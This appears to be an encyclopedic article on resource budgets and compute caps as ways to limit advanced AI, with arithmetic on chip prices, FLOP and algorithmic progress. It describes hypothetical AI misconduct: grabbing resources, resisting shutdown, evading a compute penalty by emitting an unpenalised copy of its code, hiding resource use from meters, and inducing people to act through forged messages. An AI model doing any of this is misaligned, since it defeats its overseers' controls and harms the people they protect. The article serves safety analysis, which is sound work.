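# Resource budgets for AI, and whether limits on compute can bound superintelligence

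## What a resource budget for an AI is

A resource budget for an AI is a stated limit on the amount of one or more resources the system may use, hold or obtain. These resources can include electricity, metal, money, computer time and the attention of the people who supervise the work. Engineers routinely set such limits because every program runs on a finite machine. In the AI safety debate, the limits serve as a precaution, since people who cannot be sure what a very capable system will try to do may still be able to limit its resources.

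An early one-sentence proposal came from soreff, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, under XiXiDu's post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). (The SIAI, or Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was a nonprofit that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) One reader had asked whether giving an AI only small ambitions would reduce the danger, and another had answered that a powerful system might destroy whatever stood between it and even an easy goal. soreff agreed that the size of a goal doesn't directly limit the resources an AI uses to reach it, and suggested limiting the resources instead: at most 10 kilograms of matter and 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000.

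Ten megajoules is about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly the food energy an adult eats in a day, so this is a tight budget. It is also an odd mixture of two physical quantities, a price and a flat prohibition. Read literally, the price clause caps each item the AI uses up, not the total, so the AI could use up a thousand items at $900 each if they were light enough. The budget sets no deadline and limits computer time only through the electricity used.

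More careful wording would fix most of these drafting faults. soreff also raised a harder problem, which is that the AI may think of something to use up that nobody anticipated. This would be an uncounted resource, meaning one that a plan uses but the budget does not list or measure. soreff added that corporations have a similar problem, though they at least operate on human timescales. A factory may pay for its coal, labour and land and still use up a river's clean water, because its accounts don't include the river. The neighbours then have years to notice and complain, but they might not have that long with a fast AI.

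The comment also explains why ordinary software needs no such list. A program for designing electronic circuits may change the width of a transistor, but it will not break into the controls of the production line to get a better result, because it can take only the actions its programmers let it try. An AI that can send any message to any address is not confined to a small set of actions. A budget is meant to restore some of that safety by limiting the resources the AI can use, since nobody can restrict its actions one by one.

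### Why a small goal can take a lot of resources

The best-known argument for expecting an AI to gather resources comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He starts from any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the machine works inside. He defines an intelligent system this way in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008.

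Acting on the world takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). With more of these, a system can do more towards almost any goal, or improve its odds of success. The system will therefore try to get more of them whenever the benefit to its goal outweighs the effort and risk. The goal includes no limit on taking what other people own or need unless someone adds one. This is instrumental resource acquisition, which means gathering resources because they help with almost any goal, not because they are the goal. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. He expected that without very careful design it would break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while switched off.

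Chess is an open-ended goal, because there is always another game to play. A goal with a definite end could have the same effect, though this is less obvious. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and which consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it keeps using resources to check its count, because it can never be completely certain that the count is right. Bostrom also argued that the incentive to acquire resources should grow with ability, because a system with mature technology, unlike a present-day machine, could use basic matter and energy for almost any goal.

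A little arithmetic shows why the size of the goal drops out. Let p(r) be the probability that a system reaches its goal when it has r units of some resource. Suppose that one unit gives a 99% chance of success and that each further unit removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure, so that two units give 99.9% and three give 99.99%. Then

p(r) = 1 − 10^−(r+1), and the gain from the next unit is 9 × 10^−(r+2).

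The gain from each extra unit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so a system that maximises p with no penalty for using r takes every unit it can get, whether its goal is a cup of coffee or a new city. If each unit also lowers the chance of success by one in a million, perhaps because taking it might attract attention, the system stops after five units. Even a tiny penalty changes the behaviour completely in this example, so the source of the penalty matters. It may come from the risk of getting caught, but that risk falls as the system gets more capable. A designer may instead write a penalty into the goal, so that each unit used counts against success, or leave the goal as it is and set a hard cap that forbids any use above a fixed value of r.

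The serious objection to Omohundro's argument is that it depends largely on his definition. He begins with a system that looks for whichever action is most likely to succeed, but the circuit-design program shows that useful software need not do that. The claim about "almost all goals" also concerns possible goals, and engineers do not choose goals at random. Omohundro's paper allows for exceptions, since it describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives examples of goals that would limit an AI's growth and power, such as using as few resources as possible. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues argue in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious?* that a machine with finite energy, time and data should have a built-in motive to do each task with less.

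Thrift is less reassuring than it looks, though, because a thrifty machine can still gather resources, even if it wastes less of them. Steunebrink and colleagues favor thrift partly because a machine that uses less on the present task has more left for later ones. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI safe, grants that an AI that carries out only tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. But it adds that gaining more of either power is useful at many points, and designers would presumably have to remove the incentive to do so at every one.

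Even if the objection is right, a system will tend to gather resources if it searches widely for means to its goal and nothing in that goal or its surroundings discourages it. This claim is much narrower than Omohundro's, which covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but it is still a reason to want a limit that does not depend on understanding the system's goals correctly.

Another case for budgets does not depend on the argument. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than whether a "rogue" system gets out of control. If he is right, a perfectly obedient AI with enormous resources is dangerous in the hands of whoever instructs it, so a budget has to bind people as well as machines.

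### Superintelligence and compute

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This definition sets no limit on hardware or power use, so it leaves open whether a small machine could qualify. If one could, a system might be superintelligent even under a budget that strictly limited every physical resource.

That question centres on compute, which soreff's list covers only indirectly. Compute means computing work, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. People also use the word for the hardware that does the work, which they rate in FLOP per second. A chip running at a full rating of 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. At that rate, ten thousand chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Real chips fall short of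 their rating, partly because they spend time waiting for data.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model. The developer runs a huge number of examples through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference compute goes into running the finished model, and the total rises with the number of copies running and how long each one works on a problem. Developers use experiment compute to try out research ideas, often by training models that they never release.

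Much of the same hardware can serve all three purposes, so a budget that limits only one leaves the other two unrestricted. A developer who may not train a larger model can use the idle chips to run more copies of its existing model, or to test ways of training the next one with less compute. A cap on training compute therefore limits what a developer can make in one training run, but does not limit how much computation the finished model does afterwards.

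### Kinds of budget

Steunebrink and colleagues give a simple formal version of a budget. For each resource i, someone sets a threshold b_i, and u_i is the amount the machine has used in pursuit of a goal. The machine's behaviour is acceptable as long as u_i ≤ b_i for every resource, and it has failed as soon as it crosses any threshold. A deadline is a threshold on time. They use the word "budget" more narrowly, for a threshold on energy. They insist on measuring time with a clock outside the machine, because counting the processor's own cycles would hide how fast the machine is.

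This formulation does not allow a machine to trade one entry for another, so using less energy does not give it more time. Physically, a machine can often finish sooner by using more energy, or save energy by working slowly, though Steunebrink and colleagues note that some deadlines cannot be met however much energy is used. A tight limit on one resource therefore pushes a plan towards using more of the other resources on the list, and more of whatever the list leaves out. As a result, a budget can limit only the kinds of harm that require a resource it counts.

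Budgets differ in what they limit. A prepaid phone card limits use: when the minutes have gone, the calls stop. A library that lends six books at a time limits possession, and a patient reader can still get through the whole collection. An office worker who may order supplies up to $200 has a limit on acquisition, which does not touch whatever is already in the cupboard. For things that use destroys, such as fuel, and leaving aside gifts and losses, one line of bookkeeping connects the three:

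amount held now = amount held at the start + amount acquired − amount used.

An AI cannot use more than it started with plus what it has acquired, so a cap on acquisition also caps use, provided that someone knows the starting stock. A cap on use does not cap acquisition. For example, an AI could stay within soreff's ten megajoules while obtaining the passwords to a power station, which would give it control of far more energy than it had used. Durable resources such as chips have to be counted differently, because a chip can be used again after it finishes a task.

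A budget can also be a total or a rate. The petrol in a hire car that the driver may not refill is a total. A household circuit breaker enforces a rate, since it cuts the power when too much current flows at once, regardless of how much flowed last month. A total of ten megajoules would run a 100-watt machine for just under 28 hours. A limit of 100 watts with no end date would allow the same machine more than 3,000 megajoules in a year, over 300 times as much. Fixed hardware also sets a rate limit, because it caps the FLOP per second while the total grows for as long as the machines run. A proposal to contain an AI by freezing its hardware therefore needs a time limit as well to cap the total amount of computing.

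Budgets also differ in what they cover. Some cover one task, as a travel allowance covers one trip. soreff's list is of this type, and it resets with each task, so a thousand tasks at 10 kilograms each could use up to ten tonnes. Other budgets cover one running AI, as a speed governor limits one lorry for as long as it runs. Such a budget covers all of that system's tasks together, but not those of a second copy or a sub-agent, meaning another system that the AI creates, hires or delegates work to. Omohundro suggested in his talk that if designers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build proxy agents to run the computations that it could not run itself.

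A compute limit could apply to one AI developer or to the whole world. A limit on one developer would cover every model and copy it runs, just as a factory's permit to draw water from a river covers all its pumps, but its competitors could go on without a limit. A global limit would be like the catch limit that several countries agree on for one stock of fish, but on a larger scale. It would cover every competitor, though somebody would have to add up what every developer and every state is using.

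## When a limit on resources limits harm

Every budget described so far, from soreff's ten kilograms of matter to a worldwide cap on compute, rests on the idea that great damage takes a lot of some resource, so a system that can get only a little of that resource cannot do great damage. This reasoning holds only if four premises are true.

1. Every plan that would do serious harm uses at least some minimum amount of a resource that the budget counts.
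2. The budget lies below that minimum and stays below it as technology improves.
3. The system cannot make up the difference with an uncounted resource, and cannot obtain more of a counted one.
4. The measuring and the enforcing work even when the system tries to defeat them.

Laws that restrict bulk sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, depend on the same premises. A large bomb made from it takes far more than a gardener buys. These laws fail if a gardener's bag is enough, if a bomber switches to another explosive or buys one bag from each of fifty shops, or if somebody falsifies the sales register.

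### The worst harm a budget allows

A little notation, home-made for the purpose, shows how the premises fit together. Let p be a plan that the system could carry out, h(p) the harm it would do, and c_i(p) the amount of counted resource i that it would use. The budget b sets a limit b_i on each of those resources. Then

H(b) = the maximum of h(p) over all plans p with c_i(p) ≤ b_i for every counted resource i.

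H(b) is the harm done by the worst plan that stays within every limit in the budget b. If D is the smallest harm that counts as serious, the budget prevents serious harm when H(b) < D. Suppose that every plan doing harm of D or more uses at least m_i of some counted resource i, and that each limit b_i is below the corresponding m_i. Every seriously harmful plan then breaks a limit, so H(b) < D. This result needs only those two assumptions. The premises about substitution and enforcement are there to make sure that the system really operates within b.

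"All plans" already includes plans that rely on substitutes, but substitution is still worth listing separately because people tend to check only the plans they have thought of.

Three invented plans show how H behaves.

| Plan | Money | Energy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 20,000 megajoules | 1,000 |
| B | $800 | 300 megajoules | 10 |
| C | $5 | 1 megajoule | 1 |

A limit of $1,000 rules out plan A, so H is 10. Adding a limit of ten megajoules also rules out plan B, and H falls to 1. Limiting another resource can never raise H, because ruling out more plans cannot make the worst remaining one worse. But it can easily leave H unchanged, as a limit on water would if plan C used no water.

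Better technology works in the opposite direction. It changes the conversion rate, meaning how much capability, or harm, one unit of a resource can produce at a given state of technology. Suppose that all the costs in the table halve every year. Under the money limit alone, H stays at 10 for five years. In the sixth year, plan A costs $781, and H jumps to 1,000 although the budget has not changed. With the energy limit as well, plan B becomes possible after five years and plan A only after eleven, so the second limit delays the worst outcome by five years. The example also shows that a good track record can mislead, since an observer could not have predicted the jump under the money limit from the five years in which H stayed at 10.

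This rule assumes the world's defences stay as they are. A new vaccine reduces the harm a given germ can do, so it may lower H without any change to the budget.

Nobody can calculate H(b) for a real system, because it is a maximum over all possible plans, including those nobody has thought of yet. Finding a harmful plan within the budget gives testers a lower bound on H(b), but finding none shows much less. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a similar problem in arguments about superintelligence: any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to discover.

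An upper limit on H therefore can't come from a list of known plans, but physics sometimes provides one. Melting a tonne of steel takes more than a thousand megajoules, however intelligent the planner is, so no plan that requires it fits within a budget of ten megajoules. Budgets are most convincing against harms that require a lot of resources, such as building an army of machines or running a million copies of a model for a year.

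### Harm that costs almost nothing

The obvious difficulty for the first premise is that some harms take few resources, such as harm done by a single persuasive message. AI services meter their use in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, a 500-word message costs a little over one cent. Writing ten thousand drafts and sending the best one would cost about $133.

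The message's possible effects depend almost entirely on who reads it. If it persuades a dam operator to open the gates, the destructive energy comes from the water behind the dam, but the AI's accounts include only the resources used to write the message. A budget could count messages or minutes of human attention, which would lower H. But it would also have to weight them by the reader's position, since one minute with the dam operator matters more than a thousand with people who control nothing.

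Such a message might not work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology", predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion experiments have begun to test that prediction. Even if it is right, the problem remains, because human fraudsters already talk people into ruinous decisions, and an AI system that only matched them could do the same for a few cents.

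A published recipe for a weapon raises a different problem. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, inexpensive instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today, but he expects that people will probably find some if discovery continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would probably lead to their discovery sooner.

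He argues mostly from past surprises. Before anyone understood nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. The bomb was not a recipe for ruin, though, because making the material took enormous factories. A limit on uranium therefore constrains even people who know the bomb's principle, which is simple enough to fit on a page.

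Finding a recipe and following it both take resources, but a budget on an AI limits only those used to find it, since whoever follows the recipe supplies the rest. If finding it takes a huge amount of computing or years of laboratory work, a tight budget may well prevent the discovery. Nielsen accepts that science depends on observations, some of which take a long time, and that superintelligence could not remove every such delay. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the burden that experiments on people and organisations place on society. But earlier researchers may already have made the observations. Nielsen mentions a team that accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, far more lethal. An AI that assembles its recipe from published work of that kind uses decades of other people's research, none of which counts against its budget.

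Once an AI has worked out a recipe for something harmful, a resource budget can do very little to limit the harm. Printing the recipe uses a negligible amount of resources, and the AI uses no more of its budget when additional people read it.

An AI can also stay far within its limits by getting people with much bigger budgets to do the damage for it. A forged note telling a purchasing department that stock is low might cost a tenth of a cent to write and trigger a $2 million order. A false report of contamination might lead a city to drain its reservoirs.

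Counting the spending an AI causes against its budget would require a way to identify that spending, and it would also rule out a lot of useful work. For example, an engineer might ask whether to replace a bridge, and the AI's correct answer of yes might lead to $40 million of spending. A limit on induced spending would treat that answer the same way as the forged order unless somebody judged which spending was worthwhile, and the budget was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

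### Limiting power instead of thought

Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reply to cases like these in their essay. They argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they would intervene at the step from capability to power, so most of the protection should be in the world around the AI.

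Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. The attacker may use AI to scan social media profiles, pick out targets and write a personal email to each, and then use the stolen passwords. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them. The model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. A budget applied to one task at a time has the same weakness, because each step uses few resources and looks ordinary. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and trained staff. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on procurement and screening, the stages at which someone has to obtain materials.

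In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the same hour. Automated high-speed trading may have played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker limits what traders' combined orders can do to the market, without anyone needing to know how much each trader has spent or which one started the fall. This is a much better way to handle the resource use an AI triggers in others than trying to count every consequence against the AI's budget.

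Other kinds of resource budget may still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of "least privilege", under which each user or program can access only the resources it needs for its task. This is a budget of passwords, permissions and accounts instead of FLOP. If they are right, a developer who wants to prevent harm should put more effort into limiting what an AI can access than into limiting how long it can think.

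Nielsen agrees that power is what matters, but disagrees with them about whether easily acquired knowledge can confer enough of it to cause a catastrophe. He notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the surroundings: a germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune, and the danger of long-range missiles depends on whether a working shield came first. This is compatible with relying on defences, but Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had built. An easily made self-replicating machine that consumed living things might be one. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe may be to avoid the research that leads to it.

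Much therefore depends on whether dominant recipes exist, and nobody knows. Filters and suppliers provide chances to stop an attack, but a dominant recipe would leave few or none. Nielsen admits that his expectation is an intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do because their training gives them a feel for what matter might still be made to do. The absence of any known recipe is good evidence that humans would find it hard to discover a way to cause catastrophe with few resources. It is weaker evidence that something much more capable would find it hard, and a budget for superintelligence has to cover that case.

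### Getting round the count

In all these cases the system stays within its budget and does harm anyway. It might also arrange for the budget not to apply. A proposal in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a post on the LessWrong forum, provides an example. The post proposes penalising an AI for the computing it does before it arrives at a plan with a 90% chance of success. The sample task is a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. The post suggests that an AI under this penalty will not make itself cleverer or design exotic machinery unless the task requires it, and so will produce roughly the simplest plan that works.

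The post also describes how this could fail. The AI might submit as its plan a copy of its own source code with the penalty removed. The penalty counts only the computing used to make a plan, not to carry it out. Copying code takes very little computing, so the plan would score well, and the copy would then run without the penalty. The post's remedies include keeping the AI from reading its own code and penalising long plans. Either would make the trick harder, but a short plan to hire somebody else's AI would get past both.

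The design included a second AI, with unlimited resources, used only to predict whether a plan would succeed. One commenter objected that the surest way to predict accurately would be to take over the world and use all its computing power for the prediction. Others replied that a program that only answers questions would have no reason to do this, and the discussion did not settle the point. Either way, the budget covers only one of the two AIs, so it does not limit their total computing.

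Measurement adds a simpler kind of leak. Suppose that a system can hide a fraction f of what it uses. A meter that cuts it off at a reading of b_i will then allow real use of

b_i / (1 − f).

A system that hides half its resource use doubles its effective budget, and one that hides nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. The worst harm is then H at the larger budget, which may be far above H(b). A more capable system can probably hide more, so the effective limit would loosen as the danger grew. Real AI systems have already got past limits that their operators set.

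### What $1,000 buys

The choice of unit matters as much as the size of the number. soreff's list included both $1,000 and ten megajoules, which would allow very different amounts of computing if used as limits.

Nvidia's H100 is a chip that many companies rent by the hour for AI work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. The chip draws about 700 watts at full load, and has a rating of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in AI work. Assuming that it achieves 40% of that rating, a total of $1,000 buys:

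- 1,000 / 2.95 ≈ 339 chip-hours
- 339 × 0.7 ≈ 237 kilowatt-hours, or about 854 megajoules, for the chips alone
- 339 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Ten megajoules would run one such chip for just under four hours, enough for about 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP, at less than $12 in rent. A plan that used only rented chips would therefore reach the energy limit after about one eighty-fifth of the computing that the money would buy.

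These figures depend on the date and the price used. At $2 an hour, which some longer contracts offered in early 2026, the same $1,000 would buy 500 chip-hours and about 126 times the energy limit. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The $1,000 would buy 365 chip-hours at the first price and 283 at the second.

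Over a longer period, the price has moved in both directions. An index from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so a fixed sum bought more than twice as many hours. But the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, so the same sum bought over a quarter fewer hours on those terms.

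The AI could spend the money on tokens instead. At $20 per million, again an assumed price, $1,000 buys 50 million tokens, or roughly 37.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. The budget would therefore let the AI write far more than a supervisor would have time to read in full.

Token prices and chip rents also moved in opposite directions during 2026 (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A $1,000 limit unchanged since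 May would by then have allowed about two and a half times as many tokens but, for some of those customers, only half as many chip-hours as under their old contracts. The same limit would therefore have become looser for an AI buying tokens and tighter for one renting chips at the higher rates. S&P Global Energy publishes daily prices for rented Nvidia chips in both dollars per chip-hour and dollars per million output tokens.

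An AI can also get around a carelessly drafted energy limit by buying tokens. When it sends questions to another company's model, most of the computing happens in that company's data centre, so the AI's own machine uses very little electricity. If the ten-megajoule limit covers only the AI's own machine, the AI could buy all 50 million tokens and stay within it.

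## Compute as the unit of account

The amount of computing done per dollar or per megajoule changes with prices and chips. Counting floating-point operations (FLOP) avoids this problem, because a multiplication is the same operation in any year and any country. A developer can also estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. But a FLOP count leaves out much of what goes into a capable system, and researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each FLOP.

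### What a FLOP count leaves out

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A network with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

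The formula does not account for numerical precision. A multiplication counts once whether the numbers are stored in 16 bits or, more coarsely, in 8 bits or fewer. This matters most for limits on hardware. The H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that for 8-bit, so a limit of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip would allow it under the 16-bit rating and forbid it under the 8-bit rating.

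FLOP counts also leave out memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and it often sits idle while they arrive. FlashAttention reorganises part of the calculation so that less data has to move, which saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Such a method gets more work out of each chip, so it loosens a limit on the number of chips but not a limit on total FLOP.

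The biggest omission is compute used outside the final training run, including experiments and abandoned runs. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data, or train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which is called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

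Under a cap on single training runs, a developer could stay within the limit by training its model on the outputs of an existing model that exceeded the cap. A stricter rule could add the existing model's training compute to the new model's total. That would work for deliberate distillation if the developer disclosed it, but much less well for text from other people's models that was already on the web.

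### What a training cap leaves free

Suppose a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter network under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, using ten thousand H100s that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Training takes 29 days, after which the chips can run the network. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Chips often run a model less efficiently than they train one, so suppose each achieves only 10^14 FLOP per second. Together they can produce five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies that each write about 37 words a second. After 116 days the copies will have done as much computing as the training did, but none of the computing they do counts toward the cap.

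Developers can also use this compute to improve each answer. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which takes more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but made models cost much more to run. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform about as well as a conventional one trained with 10^26.

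Running many copies of a model helps most when answers are easy to check. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes a set of tests, and its attempts are independent, then 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99). The same is true of mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But there is no easy way to choose the best of 44 drafts of a business strategy or a peace treaty, so extra copies cannot fully replace a better model.

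### Whether intelligence depends on resources

Researchers disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resources, so a cap on all compute, including the compute used to run AI, may not limit intelligence by definition. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They considered adding resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

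The AI researcher Pei Wang quotes this argument in *A General Theory of Intelligence* and rejects it. In his view, an intelligent system must be able to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its hardware is finite, new information and tasks can arrive at any moment, and its deadlines depend on the environment. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives its user no result after two seconds and no better result after seven. Wang wants a system that can handle either deadline. Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited resources. Wang objects that this leaves out a defining feature of intelligence, and that a limited system need not become more like AIXI as its resources grow.

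Neither definition gives much reason to expect a hardware cap to work. Legg and Hutter's definition measures results, so a small machine that achieved enough would count as superintelligent, just like their rat. A cap helps only if less hardware leads to worse results in practice. Under Wang's definition, an intelligent system normally works with scarce resources, so a tight cap is one more shortage for it to cope with.

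Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offer a more useful way to put the question. They criticise a standard of rationality under which a chess program counts as rational if it eventually finds the right move, even if it takes 10^50 times too long. Their alternative is bounded optimality, which means having the best program for a given machine. In simplified notation, if V(l, M) is how well program l performs on machine M in some set of tasks, then

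V*(M) = the maximum of V(l, M) over all programs l that can run on M.

A hardware cap fixes M and so sets a ceiling on performance, V*(M). But today's programs may be far below that ceiling, and nobody knows how far. Performance can rise for years on the same machine as programmers find better values of l.

### How quickly the same result gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer whose methods become three times as efficient can do with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 3 × 10^25.

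*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most frequently quoted estimate. It fitted equations to over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, separating the effect of bigger training runs from the effect of better methods. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three.

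A researcher on the 2024 paper has since listed its weaknesses in Epoch AI's survey. The equations assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and then assumed that

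capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b rises as methods improve and k says how much extra compute helps. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods and data throughout. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The annual gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

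That figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4 per year, the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the observed progress, so the method attributes more of it to better algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They excluded distilled models because those models benefit from compute used outside their own training runs.

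*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, it falls about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

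The figures for "catch-up" progress are high partly because it means reaching a level somebody else has already reached, so followers can distil the leader's model or copy its methods. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that the figure was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and newer models do more of their reasoning when they run. The author replied that a better training method is progress whatever form it takes, but accepted that trading training compute for running compute could make the comparison unfair.

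Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a harder threshold tends to produce a higher estimate, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. That is close to the 2024 figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) objects to treating such numbers as independent measurements of one quantity, since the 2024 figure concerns the cost of training a model and the 2025 figure the cost of running it.

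Epoch AI's survey found published estimates ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's own guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The evidence probably doesn't support anything more precise than "severalfold a year."

### Better data and bigger runs

The word "algorithmic" may be misleading. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains have come from better training data, though he thinks algorithmic changes have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim. They took a model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in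 compute, and better model design had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

If this holds for large models, data is an uncounted resource under a compute cap. A developer at the limit can hire people to write and filter training examples without using more FLOP. But the supply of data may run short, since most of the datasets were selections from the same scrape of the web, and Patel and Han point out that people can only filter a fixed stock so far.

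Their combined annual gain was only 1.57 times, well below the other estimates. One reason they give is that some improvements may work only in much larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

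This pattern follows if each network's avoidable error falls as a power of compute. Suppose that the old network's error is a × C^(−α) and the new one's is b × C^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two equal shows that the new network saves a factor of

(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

The saving grows with C. If α and β were equal, it would be the same at every scale.

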